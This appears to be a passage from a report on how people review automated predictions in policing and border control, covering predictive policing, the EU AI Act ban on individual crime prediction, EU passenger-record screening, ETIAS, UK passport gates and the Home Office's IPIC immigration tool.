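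Ignoring a weak tool may still be sensible. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. But officers who ignore a system don't report its errors, so nobody corrects it. Plainfield agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year.

### How patrols change the crime figures

The Markup had predictions for 38 police departments but could test only Plainfield's. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the test required knowing which locations officers had visited, and no other department supplied enough patrol records. When a predicted crime doesn't happen, the prediction may have been wrong or the police may have prevented the crime, as with VioGén's scores. The Markup could test Plainfield's forecasts because officers there had ignored them.

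A patrol can also make a prediction look right, because officers find offences that nobody would have reported. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 100 offences a month. Residents report 40 in each, and a patrol finds 20 more wherever it works. In the first month the patrol happens to be in North:

| | Actual offences | Reported by residents | Found by the patrol | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
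| North | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| South | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Software that learns from these records will send the patrol back to North. After a year the records show 720 offences in North and 480 in South, although the two are identical. A commander who checks the forecast against the records will find it right every month. Moving the patrol to South for a month would reveal the mistake, but collecting more data of the same kind would not.

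The size of this effect depends on the crime. Burglary victims often call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, whereas police find most drug possession themselves. The effect was probably weaker in the Dutch and Plainfield forecasts, which mainly covered crimes that victims report. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of how such feedback can bring more police to communities already heavily policed.

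Lists of people can produce the same feedback. In Chicago, being on the list made someone about 50% more likely to have at least one recorded street contact with police. If detectives also search a list for suspects, they are more likely to arrest someone on it. Later versions of the Chicago model counted arrests for violence and weapons, even without a conviction. An arrest that the list helped cause could therefore raise the person's score and appear to confirm the original prediction.

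A police force could measure the effect by withholding a random share of the forecasts from its patrols, then comparing victims' reports from the places officers knew about with those from the places they didn't. Field trials so far have had mixed results. Saunders and colleagues describe one in which software picked out risky places better than crime analysts did, and patrols there reduced crime. Some of the software's developers helped write that study. Another trial, of a different forecasting programme, found no fall in property crime. Plainfield's results therefore don't show that forecasts are useless to police who act on them.

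### When EU law bans predictions about a person

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. According to the law firm Freshfields, the aim is to judge people on what they have done rather than on a prediction. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity.

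The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to read the ban, though they are not binding. Under the guidelines, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarises them, three conditions must all hold:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
- The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime.
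- It does so solely from profiling, from personality traits or from both.

The Future of Privacy Forum calls this a high threshold. Systems that assess a person's risk of offending but fall outside the ban are classed as high-risk. The Act bans some of these tools but will not require human oversight of the rest until Article 14 takes effect.

On this wording, the ban would not cover forecasts like those in Plainfield, because they concern places, not people. The first Chicago list would be harder to classify. It predicted who would be killed, not who would offend, but detectives who search it for suspects are arguably using it to predict offending.

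The role of the human assessment is clearest with a list that officers always follow. Suppose two police forces each have a list of 400 names, and an officer in each force approves every name:

| | First force | Second force |
|---|---|---|
| What the police know before using the software | Nothing that links these people to a crime | A witness or fingerprint links each person to a crime |
| What the software does | Picks out people by age, address and acquaintances | Ranks the suspects by risk |
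| What the officer does | Approves every name | Approves every name |
| Likely status under Article 5(1)(d) | Banned | Allowed |

Neither officer ever overrides the software. The first officer's approval adds no facts about any crime, so it should not make the list legal. The second force had grounds for suspicion before it ran the software, so its list is probably legal even though the officer never disagrees with it. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on what the police knew beforehand.

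A third force could be harder to judge. Its officer receives a name from the software, searches the files, finds an old intelligence report and then approves the name. The word "already" counts against this force, because the officer found the facts after the prediction. But its records will look the same as the second force's if they show only that an officer assessed each case. An inspector would need to see when the police obtained each fact and when the software produced the name.

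This gives police a strong reason to put a person in the process, whether or not that person improves the decisions. Ben Green warned that human oversight can legitimise flawed algorithms. The Act partly guards against this by requiring facts as well as a person. A developer might still argue that a list does not rely "solely" on profiling because it includes past arrests. Chicago's scores show how weak that safeguard could be, since they counted arrests of people whom no court had convicted.

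Outsiders may also find it hard to learn which tools European police are using. In *Automating Authority*, a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau (2025) criticise the secrecy that the Act allows around police AI. They also describe lobbying by a group of senior police officers. The group says its lobbying brought "important changes" to EU governments' position on the Act, including on how to classify systems.

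### Attitudes and new tools in the UK

The AI Act does not apply to British police operating within the UK, which has no equivalent ban on individual crime prediction. Jorgensen and colleagues held a workshop with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to discuss 13 uses of AI in policing. All four groups that rated individual risk assessment called it an unacceptable risk. The three groups that rated area forecasts called them a medium risk, suitable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks.

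The participants objected to predicting a person's offending, however police do it, so a better-trained reviewer would not have satisfied them. They were more divided over predicting who will become a victim, which three groups rated as a medium risk and two as unacceptable. The organisers recruited mostly through a police programme on racial disparities, so the results don't represent police or public opinion in general, but they do show that some people inside the police share the objection.

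British police forces do not have to publish details of their algorithms. Jorgensen and colleagues report that only two police records had appeared under the government's transparency standard by 2025. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether officers follow a force's predictions, replace them or leave them unread.

General-purpose AI could make such predictions harder to track. Chicago's list required a research team, and the whole programme took $3.8 million in federal grants. Relins and Birks point out that a new use of a large language model requires only a prompt, and that individual staff, rather than official programmes, drive much of the uptake. An officer could paste in a set of case notes and ask which person is most likely to offend. In the EU, Article 5(1)(d) could cover this, because it bans the use of such predictions as well as their sale. But a supervisor would have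 to know about the prompt to stop it, and there would be no contract, training course or official list to reveal it.

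## Screening air passengers in the European Union

Airlines flying into or out of the European Union must send the authorities each passenger's booking details, known as the passenger name record (PNR). Software compares the records with lists of wanted people and with patterns that police associate with crime. Staff must review every hit before passing it to the police or another agency, and they reject about four in five. They disagree with their software far more often than Spanish officers, who reportedly kept 95% of VioGén's risk levels. The PNR reviewers may be more careful, or their software's results may be less accurate.

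### From the booking to the hit

Under the PNR Directive, a 2016 EU law, each member state runs a Passenger Information Unit, which receives passenger name records (PNR) and controls access to them. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviews the Directive's first two years, describes how these units work. Airlines send the records 24 to 48 hours before departure. A record may contain the itinerary, contact details, travel agent, means of payment, seat and baggage. Nobody has verified these details, and some records contain little more than a name and a flight.

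The software looks for each passenger in databases such as the Schengen Information System, national watchlists and Interpol's list of lost and stolen travel documents. If it finds a similar entry, the reviewer has to establish whether the two records concern the same person.

It also tests the record against preset criteria, which staff write from past investigations and intelligence. A criterion might flag someone who bought a ticket at the last minute, paid in cash and is flying on a route that drug smugglers use. Others flag baggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay, or a journey that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose. The reviewer must then judge whether the booking as a whole gives grounds for suspicion.

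Article 6 of the Directive requires staff to review each hit individually, by non-automated means, and decide whether the police, customs or another authority needs to act. That authority may not base a decision that significantly affects the passenger solely on the automated result.

### Four in five hits rejected

In 2019, the software flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected, and the units passed on 0.11%. The table applies these rates, and those for 2018, to 100,000 passengers.

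| Per 100,000 passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 250 | 590 |
| Passed on after review | 40 | 110 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 210 | 480 |
| Override rate (share of hits rejected) | 84% | 81% |

The European Commission cites the 0.11% figure as evidence that the systems deliver "targeted results". Few passengers come to the attention of police this way, but the percentage is small mainly because nearly all passengers are innocent and match nothing. The Commission also concedes that the national statistics are not fully standardised and can't support "hard quantitative analysis". The rise in hits from 250 to 590 could reflect new criteria, more databases or different ways of counting.

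An override rate of 81% does rule out one kind of failure, since these reviewers are clearly not approving whatever the software gives them. It doesn't show that they reject the right hits. Suppose that 60 of the 590 hits concern people whom the police have good reason to examine, and the other 530 are wrong. Three reviewers who each reject 480 hits could perform very differently:

| Reviewer | Wrong hits rejected | Error detection rate | Correct hits rejected |
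|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only wrong hits | 480 | 91% | 0 of 60 |
| Rejects hits that are hard to confirm | 450 | 85% | 30 of 60 |
| Rejects at random | 431 | 81% | 49 of 60 |

A reviewer who rejects 81% of hits at random will reject about 81% of the wrong ones, so a high error detection rate is weak evidence of skill here. The number of correct hits that reviewers reject is a much better way to distinguish skilled review from random rejection.

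One member state told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of matches because staff could not establish the passenger's identity without more data. Some of those passengers may have been the people the police wanted. The published figures don't separate these discarded matches from those where staff confirmed that the passenger was someone else.

The target prevalence effect makes this worse, because correct hits are rare in a Passenger Information Unit. Unlike officers watching London's cameras, who can expect nearly every alert to be right, reviewers in these units can expect most hits to be wrong, so their most likely mistake is to dismiss a correct one.

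They also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. In some countries the police rarely tell the unit what happened after a hit, because of confidentiality, data protection concerns or open investigations. So the unit can't tell how many of the 110 people it passed on were worth examining, and it may never hear of a suspect it wrongly let through.

### What the false hits cost

At the 2019 rate, a country with ten million passengers a year would have 59,000 hits to review, and its staff would reject about 48,000 of them. If each review took ten minutes, the work would take nearly 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs of 1,600 hours. If each took an hour, it would require about 37 full-time jobs. The Commission gives no average time in its review, but it reports that manual review can significantly increase the units' workload.

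Poor data causes much of this work. Airlines don't have to check what passengers type, and even a "Mr" attached to a surname can disrupt the automated comparison. On flights within the EU, airlines often collect no passport details, so the record lacks a date of birth. A passenger with a common name can then match a wanted person with the same name.

The Schengen Information System causes a different problem, because it includes alerts for offences too minor for the PNR Directive, often without enough detail to identify them. Some units therefore don't search it, and some search only certain types of alert. Others search everything and leave the reviewer to remove hits that the Directive doesn't cover. Removing these hits can conflict with the duty police officers usually have to act when they come across an offence.

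False hits also affect passengers, because staff read records they would otherwise not have opened. Collecting every passenger's date of birth would prevent many false hits. Some national authorities suggested this to the Commission, but it would mean collecting more data on all passengers to prevent mistaken reviews of a few.

### What the Court of Justice required

Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the country's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the Directive itself was valid. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the Directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

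The judges concluded from the Commission's figures that "at least five out of six" matches in 2018 and 2019 were incorrect. That is right for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019, when reviewers rejected 81% of matches. The judges also counted every rejected match as incorrect, although reviewers rejected some only because they couldn't confirm them.

They called the number of false hits "fairly substantial" but did not think it made the system unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime. They reasoned that its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human review. This is the kind of justification that Ben Green warned about. But the CJEU also set requirements for the review:

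- Units must have clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and must apply them uniformly.
- Reviewers must look for discriminatory results as well as mistaken ones.
- They may pass on a hit only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion.
- Units must document their reviews so that others can check them.
- Units must have enough staff and equipment to do the work.
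- The police must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

A hit based on travel behaviour does not easily meet the test of reasonable suspicion, because an innocent person flying to a funeral may also book late and pay in cash. The judges therefore required the preset criteria to take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. The ban on discriminatory results also mattered in practice, because the Commission had found in 2020 that four member states had not written the Directive's ban on discriminatory criteria correctly into national law.

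These requirements go further than most rules on human oversight, especially by giving reviewers a standard for their decisions, but they don't require a unit to measure how many errors its reviewers miss. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the judges also didn't say how many false hits would be too many. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, is more hostile to the judgment. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, it argues that the judgment accepts error-prone suspicion of travellers as long as somebody reviews it. It also doubts that any police database could meet the Court's non-discrimination standard, because discriminatory policing affects who is recorded in them.

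The judgment also gives passengers a way to challenge the review. The authorities must enable an affected passenger to understand how the preset criteria and the review criteria work. They need not reveal the preset criteria during the administrative procedure, but a court hearing the case must be able to examine them. Verfassungsblog argues that this seems to imply a duty to notify passengers when a reviewer confirms a hit, which neither the Directive nor most national laws expressly contain. Without a notice, a passenger whose bag is searched by customs officers at the airport has no reason to suspect that the way they booked their ticket led to the search.

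### Why self-learning systems could defeat the review

The Directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria. The judges concluded that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

They also argued that a reviewer has to know why the program flagged a passenger to decide whether the hit justifies suspicion and whether the criteria discriminate. If the system is opaque, the reviewer may be unable to find out why. The review would then lose its purpose, and the passenger might be unable to challenge the result effectively in court.

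If a hit is labelled "cash, booked yesterday, route used by smugglers", the reviewer can check the passenger's earlier trips to see whether this is someone who travels for work and normally books late. If the screen shows only a score of 0.87, the reviewer doesn't know which facts to question. The Dutch intelligence officers had the same difficulty with their crime forecasts.

The argument is weaker for database hits. A reviewer can compare two dates of birth without knowing how the software found the match, just as an investigator can compare two faces without understanding the program that paired them.

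A model can also be opaque without being self-learning. A developer could train a complex model on past cases, freeze it and have officials approve it. The model would no longer change by itself, but a reviewer might still not be able to tell why it had flagged a passenger. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, quotes both the judgment's ban on systems that modify themselves and its concern about opacity. The ban's wording would arguably permit the frozen model, but the concern about opacity counts against it.

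A government could reply that an opaque model might be more accurate and send fewer innocent passengers to review. That would benefit the passengers it spared, but the reviewer would be less able to help those it still flagged by mistake.

### How governments responded

Much of the early argument was about flights within the EU. The judges allowed a member state to screen all of them only for a limited time and only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable. Otherwise the state must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. Several governments saw "significant disadvantages" in selecting flights and wanted to explore alternatives, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR directive to intra-EU flights*. In a discussion paper, the Council of the EU (2022) asked them about a filter that would look for wanted people without applying preset criteria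 to the other passengers or storing their data.

In November 2022, members of the European Parliament worried that governments were trying to get round the judgment. The Commission assured them that member states wanted to comply, and it planned no legal action against any state for the time being, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

Compliance was still incomplete in March 2025, nearly three years after the judgment. That month the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). The statement advises governments on how to choose flights and recommends an initial retention period of six months, according to Agence Europe's *‘PNR’ directive*. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, said it outlined an "urgent need"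 to amend national laws in *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025). The debate has focused much more on flights and storage than on how reviewers decide, so it is unclear whether they now reject hits for better reasons than in 2019.

### ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visitors before they set out. People who can enter without a visa, such as British and American tourists, will need to apply for a travel authorisation costing €20, according to Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*. Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, which created the system, sets out the procedure:

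1. Software compares the application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds nothing, it issues the authorisation automatically.
2. If it finds a hit, staff at the Central Unit in Frontex, the EU's border agency, have 12 hours to check whether the data really concern the applicant. If they don't, the system issues the authorisation.
3. If they do, or if doubt remains, the Central Unit sends the case to a member state's national unit, which examines it by hand and decides.
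4. The applicant normally receives a decision within 96 hours of applying. The national unit can take longer if it asks for documents or an interview.

The risk indicators come from the ETIAS screening rules, which the regulation describes as an algorithm enabling profiling. Each indicator combines facts such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. These facts describe the applicant, whereas PNR criteria mostly concern how somebody travels. An applicant can't change their age or nationality the way a passenger flagged for paying in cash can use a card next time.

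When an applicant matches a risk indicator, the national unit must assess the person individually and must never refuse the application automatically. But the unit must refuse an applicant who is the subject of an alert refusing entry to the Schengen area. Staff can correct a mistaken identity in these cases, but if the alert does refer to the applicant, they must refuse even if it is unjust.

People review only the applications that the software has flagged, so they can correct a false hit but never see a dangerous applicant whom the software has cleared. The same is true of PNR screening. To find such misses, an agency would have to give its reviewers some unflagged cases too.

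A refused applicant can appeal in the member state that took the decision, under that country's law. This is a real safeguard for someone who needs to visit family or work in Europe regularly, but it is unlikely to help a tourist whose flight leaves next week.

The deadlines will make staffing critical. For every million applications, each percentage point of hits means 10,000 files for the Central Unit, or about 1,700 hours of work at ten minutes a file. Applications will presumably peak before the summer holidays. A unit that falls behind must either rush its reviews or leave travellers waiting. The AI Act's two-person rule would not prevent rushed reviews, because it covers only biometric matches and allows an exception at the border. In 2020, the European Commission said that the relationship between the Passenger Information Units and the ETIAS national units would need further examination.

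None of this has been tried on real applicants. The EU postponed the launch indefinitely in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). In *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, Corry (2026) blamed technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, which records visitors' border crossings, and expected the EU agency responsible for both systems to discuss a new plan in September. In mid-October, the launch still had no confirmed date and the application portal was closed, according to Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026). Rowland considered a launch in 2026 unlikely.

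### What the screening achieves

Police value passenger data most for finding people they did not already suspect. The European Commission describes a case in which a booking matched criteria based on earlier smugglers, leading officers to arrest a passenger with 4 kg of heroin. In another, the data showed three children travelling alone to a country outside Europe, where the authorities found a convicted sex offender waiting for them. The data also help police locate known suspects on flights within the Schengen area, where passengers normally face no border checks. National authorities told the Commission they could not have solved some cases without the records.

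The EDPB replied in a letter that a small number of case studies had to be weighed against the mass processing of data. It added that ETIAS would make one of the cases less relevant, because the authorities would identify such a traveller before the trip. This would apply only once ETIAS starts. EDRi (2020) criticised an "appalling lack of evidence" and objected that the Commission seemed to rely solely on what member states told it. For the section on data protection officers, the Commission had consulted neither the officers nor people who had complained to them.

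These criticisms are largely justified. The heroin case shows that a criterion can lead to a smuggler, but not how many innocent passengers it also flagged. The Commission's figures only follow a hit until a unit passes it on, and what happens next is hard to measure because police feedback is incomplete.

Secrecy makes outside checks difficult, because the CJEU's judgment lets the authorities withhold the preset criteria from a passenger until a case reaches court. Statewatch also criticises secrecy in police AI. Passenger data can also be used for new purposes. German health authorities used passenger records to trace infections in at least 37 cases during the pandemic, according to *Passenger data at German police* (2021), although the Commission wrote in 2020 that the Directive allowed their use only against terrorism and serious crime.

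Customs officers could test the criteria for drug smuggling without publishing them by searching a random sample of unflagged passengers and comparing the results with searches of passengers on the same flights whom reviewers had referred for a search. If they found drugs about as often in both groups, the criteria and the review together would be no better than random selection. Smugglers are rare, so the sample would have to be large, and the random searches would burden innocent people.

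## Passport gates and the officers who watch them

Passengers the software cleared before departure still have to show a passport when they land. At large British airports, most eligible passengers use an automatic gate. *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022) reported that more than 58 million travellers went through the gates in 2019. David Neal was then the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), the official who examines the Home Office's border work.

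### How the gate decides

The traveller lays a passport on a reader. The gate reads the printed data page, opens the chip and checks that the document is genuine. A camera photographs the traveller, and software compares this picture with the one on the chip. The gate also checks that the face is live and searches a watchlist for the traveller's details. If every check passes and the face-match score is above the threshold, the door opens. Otherwise the traveller goes to an officer.

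The Home Office has kept the same threshold since 2013 and aims for the gates to reject fewer than 8% of travellers. A manager told inspectors that officials choose the threshold to keep rejections manageable while remaining confident that the border is secure. The threshold therefore depends partly on how many rejected travellers the staff can deal with.

The Home Office gave the inspectors no documents showing how often the gates wrongly accept or reject people at this threshold. It expected planned new software to reject fewer than 0.1% of genuine travellers and accept about 0.01% of impostors. Neal gives the second figure as 1 in 100,000, but 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, so one of them is wrong. Either rate would be low, but an impostor using a sibling's passport would probably have a much better chance of getting through.

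### The monitoring desk and the referrals desk

Border Force, the Home Office agency that runs passport control, assigns a monitoring officer to watch the gates and a referrals officer to see the travellers the gates reject. Airports with more than five gates must also have a roving officer, who walks along the queue looking mainly for trafficked children and other vulnerable people.

The monitoring officer watches live video of up to ten gates. An alarm should sound if someone forces a door or follows another passenger in, and the system flags watchlist matches. In a false acceptance, the door opens without an alert, and the officer would have to notice unprompted that the traveller is not the person in the passport.

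At larger airports, the monitoring officer's main tasks are to see that passengers enter one at a time, deal with watchlist matches and log faults. Border Force's procedures say the officer is not a "machine minder" and has the same duties as an officer at a desk on safeguarding, customs, vulnerability and counterterrorism. Neither list includes comparing faces or otherwise checking identity, so monitoring officers probably catch very few false acceptances.

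Home Office records show 60 "control breaches" since 2018, in which a gate let a passenger through by mistake. Gate failures caused most of them. One officer said that, very rarely, somebody gets through on a relative's passport. The records can include only breaches that someone noticed, so they cannot be used to estimate how many impostors passed undetected.

The referrals officer has much more evidence: the gate's warning, the passport, and the traveller's answers to questions. Border Force says that up to 75% of rejections are for failed face matches. It tells these officers to "always assume" that the traveller may be an impostor, but nearly all the travellers they see are genuine.

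Suppose that a million travellers include 100 impostors, and the gates catch them all. If the gates reject 8% of travellers, and three-quarters of those rejections are due to the face match, the referrals officers see 60,000 people who failed the match, and one in 600 is an impostor. If the new software wrongly rejected 0.1% of genuine travellers, the officers would see about 1,100 people, and one in eleven would be an impostor. People tend to miss mismatched faces when they are rare, so better software would make the officer's suspicion far more useful.

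In 2023, the gates at Luton and Stansted were also rejecting many EU citizens because of old failed applications to live in the UK, even when a later application had succeeded. The referrals officers had to question them all. These officers also have cameras that compare a traveller's face with the passport again, but Neal (2024) reports in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* that inspectors saw nobody use them at any of the three airports they visited. He suggests this may be because so many rejections had nothing to do with faces.

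### How many gates one officer can watch

In its 2015 guidelines, Frontex advises that one officer should watch no more than seven gates on arrivals or ten on departures, because people can concentrate on only a few things at once. When travellers arrive without a break, the officer should watch for at most 30 minutes. The officer must not leave the post while the gates are running, except in an emergency, and must have a colleague available to deal with problems at the gates. At the time, France and the Netherlands had one officer for every three gates, the UK one for every five, and Portugal one for every seven.

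In 2017, Border Force raised the maximum number of gates per officer from five to ten. According to an internal evaluation, officers could cover twice as many by "doing less with each gate". Ten is above the Frontex maximum for arrivals, although the guidelines allow for more gates per officer if the system automates more steps and shows less information. Relying more on automation may be reasonable for spotting two people in one gate, but it also gives the officer less chance of noticing anything the software missed.

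### What the inspectors found

The pandemic kept Neal's inspectors from watching the gates properly in 2020 and 2021, so they relied on interviews. Some monitoring officers said they worked for up to three hours at a stretch. One found it hard to concentrate after two hours, while another did not mind because there was "not a lot" to do except look at the screen. New monitoring officers typically got about an hour of on-the-job training.

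The Home Office's *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022) accepted a one-hour limit and said managers had received the instructions again. In May 2023, inspectors visited Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted to see what had changed.

| Border Force guidance | Staff accounts, 2020–21 | Home Office reply, January 2022 | Inspectors' findings, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for 30 minutes, or an hour at most | Two or three hours was not uncommon | Accepted | 1 hour 45 minutes at Stansted, and almost 2 hours at Luton by one officer's account |
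| At least two roving officers when more than ten gates are open | Often only one | Refused to guarantee it, leaving the decision to local managers | One at each airport, even with 30 gates open at Stansted, and sometimes none |

The Home Office had by then marked the one-hour recommendation as completed. At Luton, officers said they worked longer than an hour because managers often sent their replacements to other jobs.

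Faults also took up the monitoring officers' time. At Stansted, gates failed four times in two hours, and the officers had to log the faults and try to restart the system. When one gate's exit doors jammed open, a monitoring officer left the desk, stopped the passenger and asked a colleague to confirm that the system had let the previous passenger through correctly. Neal says this prevented a possible breach, although leaving the station went against the guidance. The three monitoring officers at Stansted shared one radio.

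The report is inconsistent about whether referrals desks were left empty. It says inspectors saw desks at Heathrow unstaffed "for a significant period of time", but also that a referrals officer was always in post at all three airports. Perhaps some desks were empty while another was staffed. At Stansted, referrals officers had no radio or desk telephone, so they left their desks to knock on the duty manager's window, and some left the barrier unsecured. At Heathrow, an officer had to leave the desk to deal with a passenger who was the subject of an alert, and a manager took eight minutes to arrive.

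Neal concluded that border protection was "neither effective nor efficient". His inspectors spent one day at each airport and did not test whether an impostor could get through. Their findings are good evidence that Border Force broke its own staffing rules, but they do not show how many errors resulted.

In its reply to the second inspection, the Home Office (2024) accepted both staffing recommendations, including the one on roving officers that it had refused two years earlier. It set a deadline of 31 March 2024 and said local managers would comply while "bearing in mind the need to maintain business delivery". Managers could use that wording to justify the same long shifts at busy times. The department only partly accepted that every officer at the gates should have a radio.

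It also said it had restored detailed data on each gate. Managers had lost this data in 2021, when they moved to a new computer system that did not show how many passengers were rejected for each reason, including failed face matches. Without those numbers, a manager could not easily tell whether a gate's camera was faulty or passengers on one route were having trouble with their documents.

### Seconds per traveller

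The number of gates per officer and the length of the queue limit how long an officer can look at each traveller. For an average day, assume that the 58 million travellers of 2019 used 268 gates, the number in August 2020, and that the gates were open 18 hours a day all year:

58,000,000 ÷ 268 ÷ 365 = about 593 travellers per gate per day

64,800 seconds ÷ 593 = about 109 seconds between travellers at each gate

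An officer watching ten gates then has about 11 seconds per traveller. The opening hours are a guess, and real passengers arrive in bursts.

The waiting-time target gives a better idea of a busy period. Border Force aimed for 95% of European passengers to reach a gate or an officer within 25 minutes. Suppose three aircraft bring 600 eligible passengers into the hall at once and ten gates are open. For everyone to reach a gate in that time, one passenger must go through every 2.5 seconds, or one every 25 seconds at each gate.

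| Gates watched by one officer | Average day | 600 passengers in 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 7 | 16 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 10 | 11 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

These times are for an officer who has nothing else to do. Students in the experiment by Fysh and Bindemann made many mistakes at 2 seconds per pair, even with the two photographs side by side. Telling monitoring officers to also compare faces would therefore achieve little at busy times.

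Border Force could instead send a random sample of accepted travellers to a desk for a full check. It could also have staff try the gates with the passports of colleagues who look like them, as airports test their baggage screeners with smuggled items. These tests would show how often the gates and the officers together let the wrong person in.

### Queues and the Entry/Exit System

The EU has had to decide which checks to drop when queues grow too long. Its Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, collects fingerprints and a face photograph from non-EU visitors. Officers can then compare a returning visitor with the stored record.

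Registering everyone takes time. In April 2026, a flight from Milan to Manchester left behind more than 100 passengers who were stuck in the queue, according to Pasola's article for the consumer organisation Which?, *Entry/Exit System update*. Lilley (2026) reported in *European airports urge EES suspension as delays hit five hours* that waits had reached five hours at some airports by July. The EU refused a general suspension of the system that month, although it acknowledged problems at 20 "difficult spots" (Corry (2026), *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*).

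Border authorities could, however, stop collecting biometric data for up to six hours when queues became too long. Pasola writes that many European airports relied on these pauses throughout the summer. It is unclear how often they paused collection, because news reports give no count and travellers could not find out which airports had suspended the checks.

The automatic permission expired on 6 September. Nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for an extension, but Frontex said there would be none (Corry (2026), in *No more opt-outs for airport queues*). According to early reports that day, the average wait was 13 minutes, but the wait in Prague was two and a half hours (Corry (2026), in *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*). The European Commission has since hinted that it may allow some countries further flexibility.

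While biometric collection is paused, the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on crossing its external borders, still requires officers to examine visitors' travel documents. But officers must then compare the traveller with the passport photograph by eye, and White and colleagues found that passport officers sometimes accept the wrong person. Officers also cannot tell by eye that a visitor with a genuine passport came last year under another name, which stored fingerprints could reveal.

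The six-hour limit at least meant that someone had to decide on each pause and that the pause would end. But at Luton, supervision weakened whenever a manager sent the replacement officer elsewhere, and nobody had to decide whether the gates should stay open.

Border Force has closed gates for lack of staff before. In 2020, Heathrow withdrew the workers who guided passengers to the gates, and several passengers carrying babies got into gates meant for one person. Border Force shut the gates in Terminal 2 on 13 September and reopened them two days later, after the airport supplied four or five staff. Few passengers were travelling because of the pandemic, so closing the gates caused far less disruption than it would in a normal summer.

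## Immigration officers and automated recommendations

Immigration officers who deal with people already in the country usually work from case files, unlike officers at passport gates, who have seconds to judge each person. In Britain and the United States, software has suggested which cases to act on or what to do with the person concerned. Officers can reject these suggestions, but how often they do depends partly on how much work a rejection takes and what the software suggests by default.

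### What IPIC recommends

Eastern Eye (2024) reported that the UK Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) since 2019–20, and that about 41,000 people were facing removal action. IPIC applies what the Home Office calls business rules. Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and suggests the next immigration action for staff to consider. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the software ranks them by priority. A caseworker then accepts a recommendation, meaning that the action is appropriate, or rejects it.

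Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year seeking documents under freedom of information law. The Home Office released redacted user guides in October 2024, after the group complained to the ICO, which also enforces that law. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes the data IPIC processes, including records of detention, health and vulnerabilities, and information from the GPS tags that some people must wear on immigration bail.

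Privacy International set out its findings more fully in a complaint to the ICO in August 2025. According to the group's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* (2025), IPIC's recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referrals to other government departments. Staff can filter cases by ten criteria, including location, and the group says they can also filter by nationality. The tool can also use "associations data", which link a person to others who have had dealings with the criminal justice system.

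The Home Office says it doesn't use IPIC to decide on removal directions, immigration bail or bail conditions. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay.

Both accounts could be accurate if IPIC prompts a caseworker to review someone's bail conditions without suggesting what they should be. The Home Office describes it in much this way, as a tool that recommends which case to progress, not whether to grant or refuse anything. That difference is real, but choosing whom to consider for removal also affects people. Someone at the top of the list may soon get a letter or a visit, while anyone left off it may hear nothing for months.

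### Why accepting is easier than rejecting

According to Privacy International, the disclosed documents show that caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The documents also show that caseworkers have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group calls these features "design nudges" and argues that officials facing backlogs and targets may approve recommendations simply because it is less work.

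Suppose a caseworker gets 60 recommendations a day and must spend four minutes writing an explanation for each one they reject. Rejecting 10% of them adds 24 minutes to the day, and rejecting 25% adds an hour. Caseworkers are allowed to reject any recommendation, but a careful one who rejects more of them has to work later or clear fewer cases.

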